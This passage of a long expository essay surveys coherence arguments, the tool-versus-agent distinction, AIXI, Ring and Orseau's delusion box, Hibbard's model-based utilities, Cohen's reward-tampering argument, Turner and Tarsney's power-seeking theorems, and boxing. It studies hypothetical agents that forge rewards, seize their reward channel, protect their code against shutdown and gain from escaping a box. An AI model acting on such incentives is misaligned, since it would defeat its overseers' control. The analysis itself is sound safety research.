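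Levine suggests that competition may eliminate such agents over time, leaving ones that seem to maximise something even if nobody designed them to. Philosophers have also constructed money pumps for violations of the other axioms.

The strength of this pressure depends on the system's environment. A program with circular preferences loses nothing if no one offers it the trades, and the company that sells the program has little reason to exploit it this way. Even a capable system may not remove every such fault, since finding and fixing one may take more resources than the fault wastes. The money pump shows what could happen to an incoherent agent in an unfavourable environment, but it doesn't show that every capable system will be coherent.

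### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised an objection that would apply even if every capable system satisfied the axioms. According to Ronny Fernandez's summary in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can maximise a utility function without having goals in the ordinary sense.

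Shah supported the claim about behaviour with a construction. Take any policy, meaning a complete rule for what a system does after each possible history. Then define a utility function that scores each action *a* in the light of the history *h* before it:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

Any policy maximises the total reward from a function that gives 1 at each step for the action the policy takes and less for any other action. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 3 maximises a function that gives 1 for each correct sum, and a faulty one that shows 6 maximises a different function. Even a robot that twitched at random maximised a function that rewarded exactly that sequence of twitches.

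Adding up the scores works for a system that runs forever, which is the case Shah had in mind, but it can fail for one that may stop. A calculator that expects to answer ten sums before someone switches it off would score 10. If one wrong answer would keep it running for a hundred sums, giving that answer would score 99, so a system maximising this function would give it, but the real calculator would not. A stricter function gives a whole history 1 if every action in it matches the policy and 0 otherwise, which removes the reward for staying on.

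Even the ticket buyer is a perfect maximiser if its utility function assigns 1 to the history in which it makes its three trades and 0 to all others. Under that function, losing $3 was the best thing it could have done. The money pump works as a criticism only if the evening ticket at the end counts as the same outcome as the evening ticket at the start, and a utility function over histories can treat them as different.

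Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but he based this on facts about people and technology. He denied that the theorem alone could establish it. That seems right, and it removes the quickest argument against tools. If a calculator already qualifies as an expected utility maximiser, proving that every very capable system will be one doesn't prove that any of them will be an agent.

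### Scoring only the outside world

The obvious fix is to define the utility function only over states of the external world. For example, a calculator's display is wired to a lamp that lights when the display shows 5. On Monday someone enters 2 + 3, the calculator shows 5 and the lamp comes on. On Tuesday an engineer reverses the wiring so that 5 turns the lamp off, and the calculator still shows 5 for the same sum. If the utility function depends only on whether the lamp is lit, Monday's answer suggests a preference for light and Tuesday's for darkness. The only function that fits both days assigns light and darkness the same utility.

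A system that wanted the lamp on and knew about the wiring would show 5 on Monday and something else on Tuesday. Levine uses a similar test on a thermostat. If someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat cools the room and calls for more output as the temperature falls. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would need to know what each mechanism does.

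With this restriction, the theorem could separate tools from agents, because only a tool would be indifferent to the lamp. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't require outcomes to be states of the external world, or forbid total indifference between such states, so either condition needs a separate argument.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tried to supply a suitable definition in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He examined Yudkowsky's claim that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" and concluded that Shah was broadly right, although the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. Ngo considered a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are about where to be, this is a money pump that costs $150. If they are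 about whole trajectories, the traveller may like going in circles.

Restricting preferences to the state of the world at a single moment would rule out some sensible goals. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read a book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment might not contain enough evidence to show whether the author succeeded, because records may be lost or false.

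The restriction also excludes less behaviour than it seems to. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so he is strictly in a new state. An observer who sees only some of an agent's choices can also explain them by supposing that the agent is indifferent between the options or has strange enough beliefs. Ngo later wrote that he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had compared, but he still endorsed the essay's overall argument.

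A coarser set of outcomes would avoid the trivial cases. Suppose two histories count as the same outcome unless something that shapes AI systems, such as a training process or a market, would treat them differently. No one cares which random sequence a robot twitches in, so no utility function could favour one sequence over another, and the twitching robot would no longer automatically count as a maximiser. Ngo answered that this relies on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that the coherence argument adds little once someone has those facts.

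Fernandez accepted that Shah's argument was technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity is one candidate. A function that rewards one random sequence of twitches has to list the whole sequence, while "win the game" is far shorter than a table of a chess program's moves in every position. Having a short utility function therefore distinguishes the chess program from the twitching robot. But the calculator also has a short utility function, which gives 1 when the display shows the correct sum. That function scores only the calculator's output, so simplicity can show that a system has an objective without showing that the objective concerns anything outside the system.

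### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Critics also question completeness. An agent may have no preference between two things without being indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between two jars that each contain $10, adding $1 to either jar will make it prefer that jar. Someone choosing between a painting and family letters may have no preference, and still have none when the painting comes with an extra $1. Their preferences then have a gap, which violates completeness.

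Such an agent can run into a money pump. It starts with the painting and $10. It has no preference between that and the letters, so it may trade for the letters. It may then trade the letters for the painting and $9. It has now lost $1 and is worse off by its own preferences, since it prefers the painting with $10 to the painting with $9.

But its preferences didn't require it to make both swaps. The agent can adopt a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having turned down the painting and $10, it will refuse the painting and $9 and keep the letters. Following the rule doesn't go against its preferences here, because it never preferred the painting and $9 to the letters.

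The rule also never makes the agent act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. Suppose it turns down A, and the rule later forces it to take C even though it prefers B to C. The rule must have excluded B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so every later option was worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

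This agent doesn't maximise expected utility, because its preferences violate completeness, one of the axioms the theorem needs. Yet the money pump for completeness cannot exploit it. The leading money pumps for the other three axioms assume complete preferences, so they don't settle whether a competent system must maximise expected utility either.

Some critics conclude that there are no coherence theorems, meaning proofs that an agent must either maximise expected utility or expose itself to pointless losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects preferences with utilities and contains no condition about losses. *Dutch book* theorems show that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The *complete class theorem* from statistics covers policies that do worse than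 an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Shah thought this went too far, although he also denies that coherence theorems alone show AI to be dangerous. He replied that a small coherence theorem is easy to write down. If an agent quotes a price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps leaves it back where it started but with less money, then its preferences contain no cycles. The critics agreed that this is a theorem but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than having a utility function. Shah himself noted that the theorem also assumes completeness, since the agent must be willing to price every swap.

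A more practical reply is that real agents don't know in advance which trades they will face, so their rule may end up excluding every good option left. On this view, training systems to solve problems without getting stuck will also tend to make their preferences more complete. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about training, and losses under uncertainty may come from missing information rather than gaps in preferences.

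Completeness matters less to the dispute about tools than it first appears. The agent with the painting has preferences about objects in the world, so it isn't a tool, even though it doesn't maximise expected utility. A calculator is a tool, yet it maximises the function in Shah's construction. Maximising expected utility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent.

### Where a goal could come from

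Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards goals. This pressure is easy to picture in a system that already has some goals. Suppose a warehouse robot plans its deliveries but also stops by reflex at every blue door. The reflex delays the deliveries, so if the robot can modify itself, its planning gives it a reason to remove the reflex. Over time its behaviour would become more consistently about deliveries. A calculator has no comparable starting point, because it isn't pursuing any result in the world that improving itself would help achieve.

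A recent defence of the coherence argument starts from training. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by scoring its actions with a numerical reward. If the reward depends on later results, training will penalise a system that wastes energy going in circles, so the system is unlikely to learn a preference for circling. Suppose developers give a delivery program 10 points per arrival and subtract 1 for each mile. A direct trip of 5 miles scores 5, and the same trip with a 3-mile circular detour scores 2, so training favours the direct trip.

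This argument answers Shah's challenge by adding the missing premise that the system cares about outcomes because it was scored on them in training. Its critics accept that an argument of this form can work, and insist only on keeping it separate from the claim that a system that cares about outcomes will be dangerous if it is competent enough.

The added premise also makes the result depend on what earns points in training. If developers give a program one point for each correct sum, harder training removes more errors, but the lamp attached to the display never affects the score. Knowing a system's reward is not enough to know its goal, because, as Levine notes, a system trained on a reward often does not pursue that reward in use, especially when conditions differ from those in training. He thinks a theory that could predict a system's goals from its training would be an important advance.

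Some theorems show that competence forces a system to have knowledge. Levine describes a result by Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel that any agent able to pursue a large enough family of goals with many steps must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, meaning that an algorithm can extract the model from the agent's policy. For goals that chain together *n* smaller goals, the bound on the error in each extracted probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so going from 100 smaller goals to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of ten.

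The theorem shows how to work out a system's model of the world when its goals are already known. Levine adds that working out both from behaviour alone is impossible in general, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and models. A driver who takes a slow road may want the view or may wrongly believe that the motorway is closed. A proof that very capable systems understand the world therefore does not show what, if anything, they are trying to do.

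### Long tasks and persistent wanting

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) offered an argument that doesn't rely on the axioms. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he responded to people who said that language models had turned out not to want very much and that those who had expected agents should change their minds. He apologised for being vague and said the point seemed almost tautological to him.

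Soares says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. No one says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. They could say this without making any claim about its inner workings.

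Soares's examples of long tasks include new large-scale engineering projects. Such a project requires getting the world into an unusual state even though suppliers fail, measurements turn out wrong and plans stop working. Success takes skill at noticing each problem, finding a way round it and returning to the original aim. Soares therefore thinks that this skill and wanting, as he defines it, will tend to develop together. He extends the claim to oracles, arguing that a system good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and that "answer questions" would probably not be the main one.

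The argument works best for tasks where a system must act while the world changes. His other example, a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing, fits less well. A writer can decide on the ending, note it down and plant hints in earlier chapters without having to overcome any obstacle. Designing a rocket may likewise take enormous skill without requiring the designer to respond to events. Extending the argument to oracles takes a further step, because a system can work out how a plan should respond to obstacles without responding to any itself.

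Critics make this point by asking where to draw the boundary of the system. A heating controller, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees and uses a calculator to find how far the temperature has fallen. At 17 degrees, the calculator returns 3. If the main heater breaks, the controller switches to a spare, and the calculator still returns 3. The controller as a whole has an objective about the room, but it is not useful to describe the calculator as having preferences about anything outside its own calculation.

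A language model can play the calculator's role. Suppose a program repeatedly asks a model for the next step towards some goal, carries out the step and reports what happened. If the program and model together overcome obstacle after obstacle, they want the goal in Soares's sense. But the model itself may only be answering each question, and would answer just as readily for someone with the opposite goal.

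Defenders of Soares reply that this still counts as wanting. A system that pursues whatever its user asks for has goals while it pursues them, even if people can see and change those goals. That visibility and control may make the system safer, but Soares claimed only that wanting would accompany success at long tasks, not that the wants would be hidden or beyond control. This makes his claim easier to defend, but less damaging to the idea that a capable system can be a tool. It is harder to tell whether the model inside the program selects each answer for its correctness or for what will happen after the program acts on it, because the system could succeed at a long task either way.

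AI systems have become much better at long tasks since Soares wrote. Levine reports that their *time horizon* rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. The time horizon is the length of software task that a system completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. He adds that this measure tracks behaviour but doesn't settle what a goal or a belief is.

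*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) studies skills closer to those in Soares's argument. It proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks, and presents simple tests for them. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. Scores on three other tests correlated with SWE-bench scores at above 0.8.

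These results, which the researchers call preliminary, fit Soares's expectation that systems which do well on complicated tasks will also adjust well to obstacles. But more capable models tend to do better on most tests, which could produce the same correlation. The researchers also supplied the goal in each test. To test for wants that persist across situations, they would have to change or remove the goal and see what the system still steers towards. One critic of Soares predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing novels with foreshadowing, without any such general drive, and asked for a bet that could settle the disagreement. Another participant answered that nobody yet understood the difference between tools and agents well enough to write the terms of the bet.

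## Theorems on ideal agents that differ only in their utility function

Mathematicians can avoid some of this vagueness by defining an agent with unlimited intelligence and working out what it would do with different utility functions. These agents are all equally capable, so any difference in their behaviour comes from their objectives.

### AIXI

The usual starting point is AIXI, the ideal agent on which Karnofsky based his fixed printing procedure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

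On each turn, AIXI sends its environment an action and receives an observation, which includes a number called the reward. AIXI isn't given the environment's rules, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2^(−*n*), so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI drops the programs that don't reproduce the observations so far and uses the rest to predict the results of each course of action.

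Let *h* be the history so far, *ha* that history followed by action *a*, and *hao* the same with observation *o* added. AIXI's choice rule then has three lines:

next action = the *a* with the highest *V*(*ha*)

*V*(*ha*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *ha*) × *V*(*hao*)

*V*(*h*) = *w* × *u*(*h*) + max *V*(*ha*)

The first line picks the most valuable action. The second averages over the observations that might follow, weighted by the probabilities the remaining programs assign them. The third adds the utility of the present moment, *u*(*h*), to the value of the best action available next. The weight *w* sets how much utility at that time counts. In AIXI, *u*(*h*) is the latest reward.

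No agent earns a higher average expected reward than the ideal agent across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. A specialised system may still do better in a given environment.

The probabilities in the second line don't depend on *u*. By themselves they make a pure predictor, much like the passive machine that Legg described in 2008. Changing only *u* gives an equally intelligent agent with a different goal. Writing the rule this way therefore assumes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so results about AIXI can't support the thesis and can only show what would follow if it were true.

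### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, kept this rule and compared four agents with different versions of *u* and *w*:

- The *reinforcement-learning agent* scores the latest reward and counts all rewards equally up to a fixed number of steps ahead. AIXI is an agent of this type.
- The *goal-seeking agent* scores 1 when its observations meet a set condition, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the value.
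- The *prediction-seeking agent* scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The *knowledge-seeking agent* scores a history more highly the less probable it was. It therefore seeks observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible.

Ring and Orseau then gave each agent a *delusion box*, a mechanism that can change observations before they reach the agent. Each action includes a small program for the box to run. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, and the agent can leave it that way.

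Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent assigns probability *p* to the box's existence and expects an average reward of *r* per step without using it. If the box exists, the agent can make it show the maximum reward, 1, at every step, so using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if a world without a box would always pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not earlier. This threshold is 67% when *r* is 0.5 and 91% when *r* is 0.9. An agent that explores its environment can become confident enough that the box exists to pass this threshold.

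The goal-seeking agent can use the box to display whatever observations satisfy its goal. Suppose the box could display them in 3 steps, while achieving the goal without it would take 10. Since each step halves the value of reaching the goal, using the box is the better choice if the probability that this works exceeds 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, because a simple, repetitive display is much easier to predict than the real environment.

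The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it wrote the box's program, so it can learn little from the output. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal version will not use the box consistently, and they expect one that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly. They call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because the results lack full proofs. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) does prove that the knowledge-seeking agent explores its world optimally in the long run, for a certain class of weights *w*.

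All four agents have objectives over observations, but only three delude themselves. Those three can meet their objectives by forging a reward of 1 or observations that are easy to predict. The fourth doesn't delude itself because it seeks surprise, and a message it wrote itself can't surprise it.

Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as designed. But it could still be dangerous, since it seeks knowledge about every part of its environment, presumably including people, and its utility function doesn't penalise breaking things to see what happens.

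### Deluded agents that protect themselves

A reinforcement-learning agent that can show itself perfect rewards can still have a reason to protect its code. Ring and Orseau studied an agent that controls the rewards it sees through a box, in an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. The agent's reward is then 1 exactly when its code is intact. An agent whose only aim was to preserve its code would have the same utility function, so the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like it.

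The inequality for the chess robot explains why. The agent adds up future rewards, so if it were switched off, it would lose every reward it would have shown itself. An agent whose objective is defined over its observations can therefore have reasons to control things outside itself, even though it doesn't value them for their own sake.

The other two deluded agents face a harder choice because using the box hides the real world from them, including any threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

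The wiki entry *Delusion Box* says Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes a boxed agent based partly on AIXI, says that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually takes over its own reward.

None of Ring and Orseau's agents has an objective over outputs, but the same choice rule works with one. Suppose each observation is a mathematical statement, and the agent scores 1 if its next action is a valid proof that fits on one page. Even an ideal agent will fail when no such proof exists. If the agent counts its scores on the next hundred statements, it benefits from the delusion box, which can replace every difficult statement with a trivial one. The box no longer helps if *w* is zero for everything after the current proof, because the current statement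 has already arrived. To make this agent indifferent to its surroundings, the objective must therefore score only outputs and also be myopic.

### Scoring a model of the world

Self-delusion also makes an agent useless, since a robot that watches a forged reward signal does no work. Omohundro's remedy was to score the world itself, but an agent has access only to its observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that it should first infer a model of its environment and then score the states in that model:

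*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

Here *q* is the model that best explains the agent's history, and *z* is a possible history of the model's hidden states. The agent scores each *z* and takes the average of the scores, weighted by probability. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear. He is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from this mental model.

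In one of his two worked examples, a hidden switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It sees the switch on a display that it can also overwrite. The agent leaves the display alone, because it can then predict three steps out of four with certainty and the fourth half the time, for an average of 0.875. If it kept overwriting the display, it would have to guess and would average 0.5. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would overwrite the display, because it scores predictions of the display instead of the switch. It could write a constant value there and score 1 at every step.

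The two agents are equally intelligent and face the same switch and display. They make opposite choices because one agent's objective depends on what it sees and the other's depends on what it infers about the world.

Hibbard acknowledged that two examples don't amount to a general proof. If the environment is completely predictable, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an inaccurate model causes much simpler accidents than self-delusion, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

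Hibbard proved that an agent won't rewrite its utility function to make delusion attractive, assuming that it changes its program only for a strict improvement, it discounts the future at a constant rate, and the environment can't read or alter its program. The agent judges each possible change by its present utility function, and by that standard no replacement is better than keeping it. The proof applies to any utility function, so an agent with a harmful one wouldn't change it either.

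Hibbard's design makes an agent more useful without making it a tool. The agent has a reason to protect its ability to observe the world, and Hibbard expected that such utility functions might also motivate agents to improve that ability. Omohundro's reasons for an agent to survive and acquire resources would still apply.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

A utility function that scores parts of a model works only while those parts remain in the model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, leaving it without a clear way to score anything. De Blanc called this an *ontological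 crisis*, where an ontology is an agent's inventory of what exists.

He proposed translating the utility function by finding a map from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. A good map lets each model simulate the other. If someone translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should nearly match the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

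De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers the corridor has five. He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, the two ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, and the new middle position corresponded about equally to the two old middle positions. The agent would therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

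The method works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. De Blanc described it as ad hoc and hoped it would encourage better solutions. The problem becomes more serious as agents become more capable, because they are more likely to replace the model of the world that their designers understood.

AIXI avoids ontological crises by scoring only its observations, which stay the same kind of thing whatever it learns about their causes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and reward is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. He also assumed that the symbols an agent can output stay fixed. An objective over outputs, such as producing a valid proof, should therefore also survive a change in the agent's model of physics. This is a practical advantage for any task where people can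 define success without mentioning the outside world.

### An agent that has to learn its goal

In Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, reward is the goal by definition. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that using rewards only as evidence of what people want would not be enough to avoid the problem. Suppose people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, and the agent has to work out what it is. The agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent has received was also a reward that someone sent.

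A hypothetical cleaning robot receives an average reward of 0.8 per step from its supervisor and has 1,000 steps left. It believes that either clean rooms or the reward signal matters, and it considers producing the signal on its own. If the signal matters, the robot gains 0.2 per step by doing this, or 200 in total. If clean rooms matter, it loses 0.8 on a one-step trial and then goes back to cleaning. The trial is worthwhile if the robot gives the signal hypothesis a probability above 0.4%. When it runs the trial, it receives a reward of 1 in a dirty room, which fits the signal hypothesis and is evidence against the other.

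The argument by Cohen and colleagues assumes an advanced agent that learns its goal and plans in an environment it doesn't know. In the cleaning example, the robot must also think of the signal hypothesis, find it plausible enough to test and be able to test it easily. Whether it can keep control of the signal depends partly on whether people can stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* lists the assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that can be won. It adds that another assumption fails for simple systems with restricted actions.

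Cohen and Hutter also described the argument in The Decoder, a news site about AI. They wrote that people would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent. This conclusion depends on both capability and objective. Besides being confused about its goal, the agent must be able to win against people, and its objective must make a long future of secure reward worth fighting for.

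Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies and their main concerns about each. The remedies include myopia, training the agent to imitate people, making it averse to risk, and having it infer people's goals from their behaviour. Most change what the agent pursues or how it chooses, rather than how intelligent it is. The cleaning robot shows why myopia might help. If only the current step counts, tampering can gain 0.2 or lose 0.8, so the robot would tamper only if it were more than 80% confident that the signal is what matters.

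### Why most goals favour more options

Other theorems concern what to expect of an agent whose goals are unknown. Alexander Turner and co-authors published the best-known results in 2021. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that they studied an agent that moves forever through a finite set of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. To make claims about most goals, Turner and his co-authors consider what happens when the same rewards are rearranged among the states.

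For example, an agent might choose between options A and B, then press one of three buttons. All three buttons lead to the same outcome after A, but each leads to a different outcome after B. If the utilities of the four possible outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility. Three of the four come after B, so B is the best option with probability 3/4.

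Suppose B leads to three of the four outcomes, and the utilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. There are 24 ways to assign these utilities to the outcomes, and in 18 of them, or 75%, B leads to the outcome worth 0.9. If B led to 99 outcomes instead of three, and the alternative still led to one, that share would rise to 99%.

This argument depends on little more than the agent's choice changing when its goal does. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) used this idea to extend the results beyond perfectly rational agents to *retargetable* decision-makers, which can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their parameters.

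Now suppose the utility function scores only the record of which options the agent chose and which buttons it pressed, regardless of what happened in the world. There are six possible records, three that start with A and three that start with B. If we draw their utilities independently, each record is equally likely to be the best, so B is best with probability 1/2. The agent still chooses perfectly and knows just as much about the outcomes, but it no longer tends to prefer the option that gives it more influence over them.

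This symmetry depends on the agent pressing the same number of buttons after either option. If the agent switches off after one press under A but can make two presses under B, three records are possible after A and nine after B. The chance that B is best is then 9/12, or 3/4 again.

| What the utility function scores | Possibilities after A | Possibilities after B | Chance that B is best |
|---|---|---|---|
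| Outcomes in the world | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Record of presses, with one button press after either option | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Record of presses, with one button press after A and two after B | 3 | 9 | 3/4 |

An objective over outputs therefore removes the general tendency towards influence in this example, but not necessarily the tendency to keep running. To remove both, the objective could score only the next button press, with A and B each offering the same three possible scores. The same combination of output scoring and myopia made the delusion box useless to the theorem-proving agent.

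The numbers also depend on what counts as a separate outcome. If B's three outcomes differ only in the colour of a light that no one cares about, their utilities should be nearly equal, and the chance that B is best falls to about one half. Neither a utility function nor a random draw can determine which differences matter.

### How far the theorems predict power-seeking

Philosophers disagree about how much these results show. According to Tarsney, David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the theorems don't show what they are claimed to show and offer no strong support for fears of catastrophe. In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow accepted that agents with many different goals would share some instrumental goals, but didn't think seeking power was one of them. Gallow also warned that some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful. If power means the ability to achieve one's goals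 without giving anything up, for example, then everyone with goals has a reason to want it.

Tarsney also thought the theorems provide only limited support for a claim about a wide range of goals and situations, because they make specific assumptions about an agent's rewards and the decisions it faces. He tried to prove something more general.

Tarsney's agents make a finite series of choices, with chance events in between, and maximise expected utility over the final outcomes. He treats this as a substantive assumption and doubts arguments that every highly optimised agent would have to satisfy it to avoid sure losses. He then supposes that the agent's utility function comes from a random draw that favours no outcome and rules out no combination of utilities.

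In his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, because there it can always get the best result available in the weaker position and can sometimes do better. If the more powerful position extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

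Tarsney argues that these proofs are useful, though elementary. They support the claim that an agent may take a risk or give something up to reach a more powerful position. They also support the claim that survival is useful, since an agent that stays on can usually get the same results as being switched off by doing nothing. Similarly, an agent that gets free information can always ignore it and act as it would have otherwise.

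Real choices rarely fit these definitions, because each option usually rules out something another allows. Tarsney therefore also considers definitions that compare the range of available results without requiring one set of results to contain the other. Some of these still predict a tendency towards power, but he proves that no definition can both rank every pair of positions and predict what a random agent will tend to do.

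Suppose there are four final outcomes. In position X, the agent can eliminate one outcome and give each of the others a probability of 1/3. In position Y, it can give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one terrible outcome and 1 to the rest prefers X, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one excellent outcome and 0 to the rest prefers Y, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is.

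The problem becomes smaller when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control. Almost any agent that cares about outcomes would want the ability to bring about nearly any outcome, unless the alternative is already very good or gaining that ability would require very large sacrifices. Tarsney expects the theorems to be less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power carries great risks. Greater capability can therefore make power-seeking easier to predict by making near-total control achievable.

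This gives some support to the view that danger comes with capability, but the argument assumes that the agent cares about final outcomes. Tarsney notes that an agent might also have preferences about its own actions, including a strong aversion to seeking power, which would rule out any guarantee about what it will do. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should consider an attraction to power-seeking as likely as an aversion, so some tendency towards power might remain. In the button example, random bonuses for choosing A or B would still leave B somewhat more likely, but very large bonuses would bring the chance of choosing B close to one half.

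Tarsney also points out that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If a group of friends would all accept whatever pizza topping any one of them suggested, each friend has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Limited computers and learned goals

No computer can run AIXI, because evaluating every possible program is uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but that the simplest ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for modest gains. They still regard general versions as impractical. A real agent has to use shortcuts, which may prevent it from finding a delusion box or noticing that one option would keep more possibilities open. Greater capability can therefore reveal an incentive that the objective already contained, as better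 predictions did for the route planner.

AIXI is also not a natural model of an agent with a body or a computer to protect. It considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it can't represent itself as part of the world. Ring and Orseau dealt with this by putting the agent's code inside the environment and running it on an infinitely fast device outside. Genewein and colleagues mention a more recent extension of the theory in which agents are part of their environment and can reason about one another, but there is still a large gap between the theory and present AI systems.

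They also see some similarity to current practice, since training a large model to predict text can be understood as a limited approximation to the predictor in AIXI. Planning would then come from additional software around the model or from further training with rewards. They consider it an open question how far such systems learn to make decisions as AIXI does. If prediction and planning stay separate, people could improve the predictor without giving it an objective over the world, but the theory doesn't establish whether training will keep them separate.

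The theorems also assume a utility function that someone wrote down or drew at random. A developer who trains a model with rewards doesn't choose its goals in either way. The choice of training tasks makes some goals far more likely than others, and, as Levine noted, a model often doesn't pursue the reward it was trained on. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* raises the objection to Cohen's argument that trained models may not optimise reward. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of future AI systems will resemble a random draw, and he allows that they might predictably lead the systems to avoid power. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out which goals training produces.

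## How confinement works with, or against, the objective inside

AIXI's definition doesn't limit which parts of the world its actions can reach. A developer could limit a real system by boxing it, for example by allowing it only to print text for one person to read. The effect of the box depends on the objective of the system inside.

### The same box around two planners

Suppose the route planners have an internet connection. The planner that scores routes on a fixed map has no use for it. The planner that scores the driver's arrival time has another way to affect the trip. If this planner expects trips to average 30 minutes when it uses only the screen and 25 minutes when it also uses the connection, the connection is worth five minutes a trip to it.

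When the developer cuts the connection, the map planner's scores stay the same. The arrival-time planner loses five minutes a trip, so it has a reason to restore the connection if it would lose less by doing so than by going without it. Its only means of influence is the messages on its screen. The box limits what this planner can do, but the planner would still gain from doing more.

When an oracle's objective is over its outputs, the box is a second safeguard. A well-designed oracle of this kind would not use an internet connection even if it had one, and the box protects people in case the designers made a mistake. Karnofsky relied on a similar distinction when he insisted that his tool differed from an agent kept in a box.

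A box can also hide the difference between the two planners, as a poor model of drivers did. If the box blocks the false warning, both planners choose route 2, and someone who tested them only inside the box might conclude that the arrival-time planner was safe to release.

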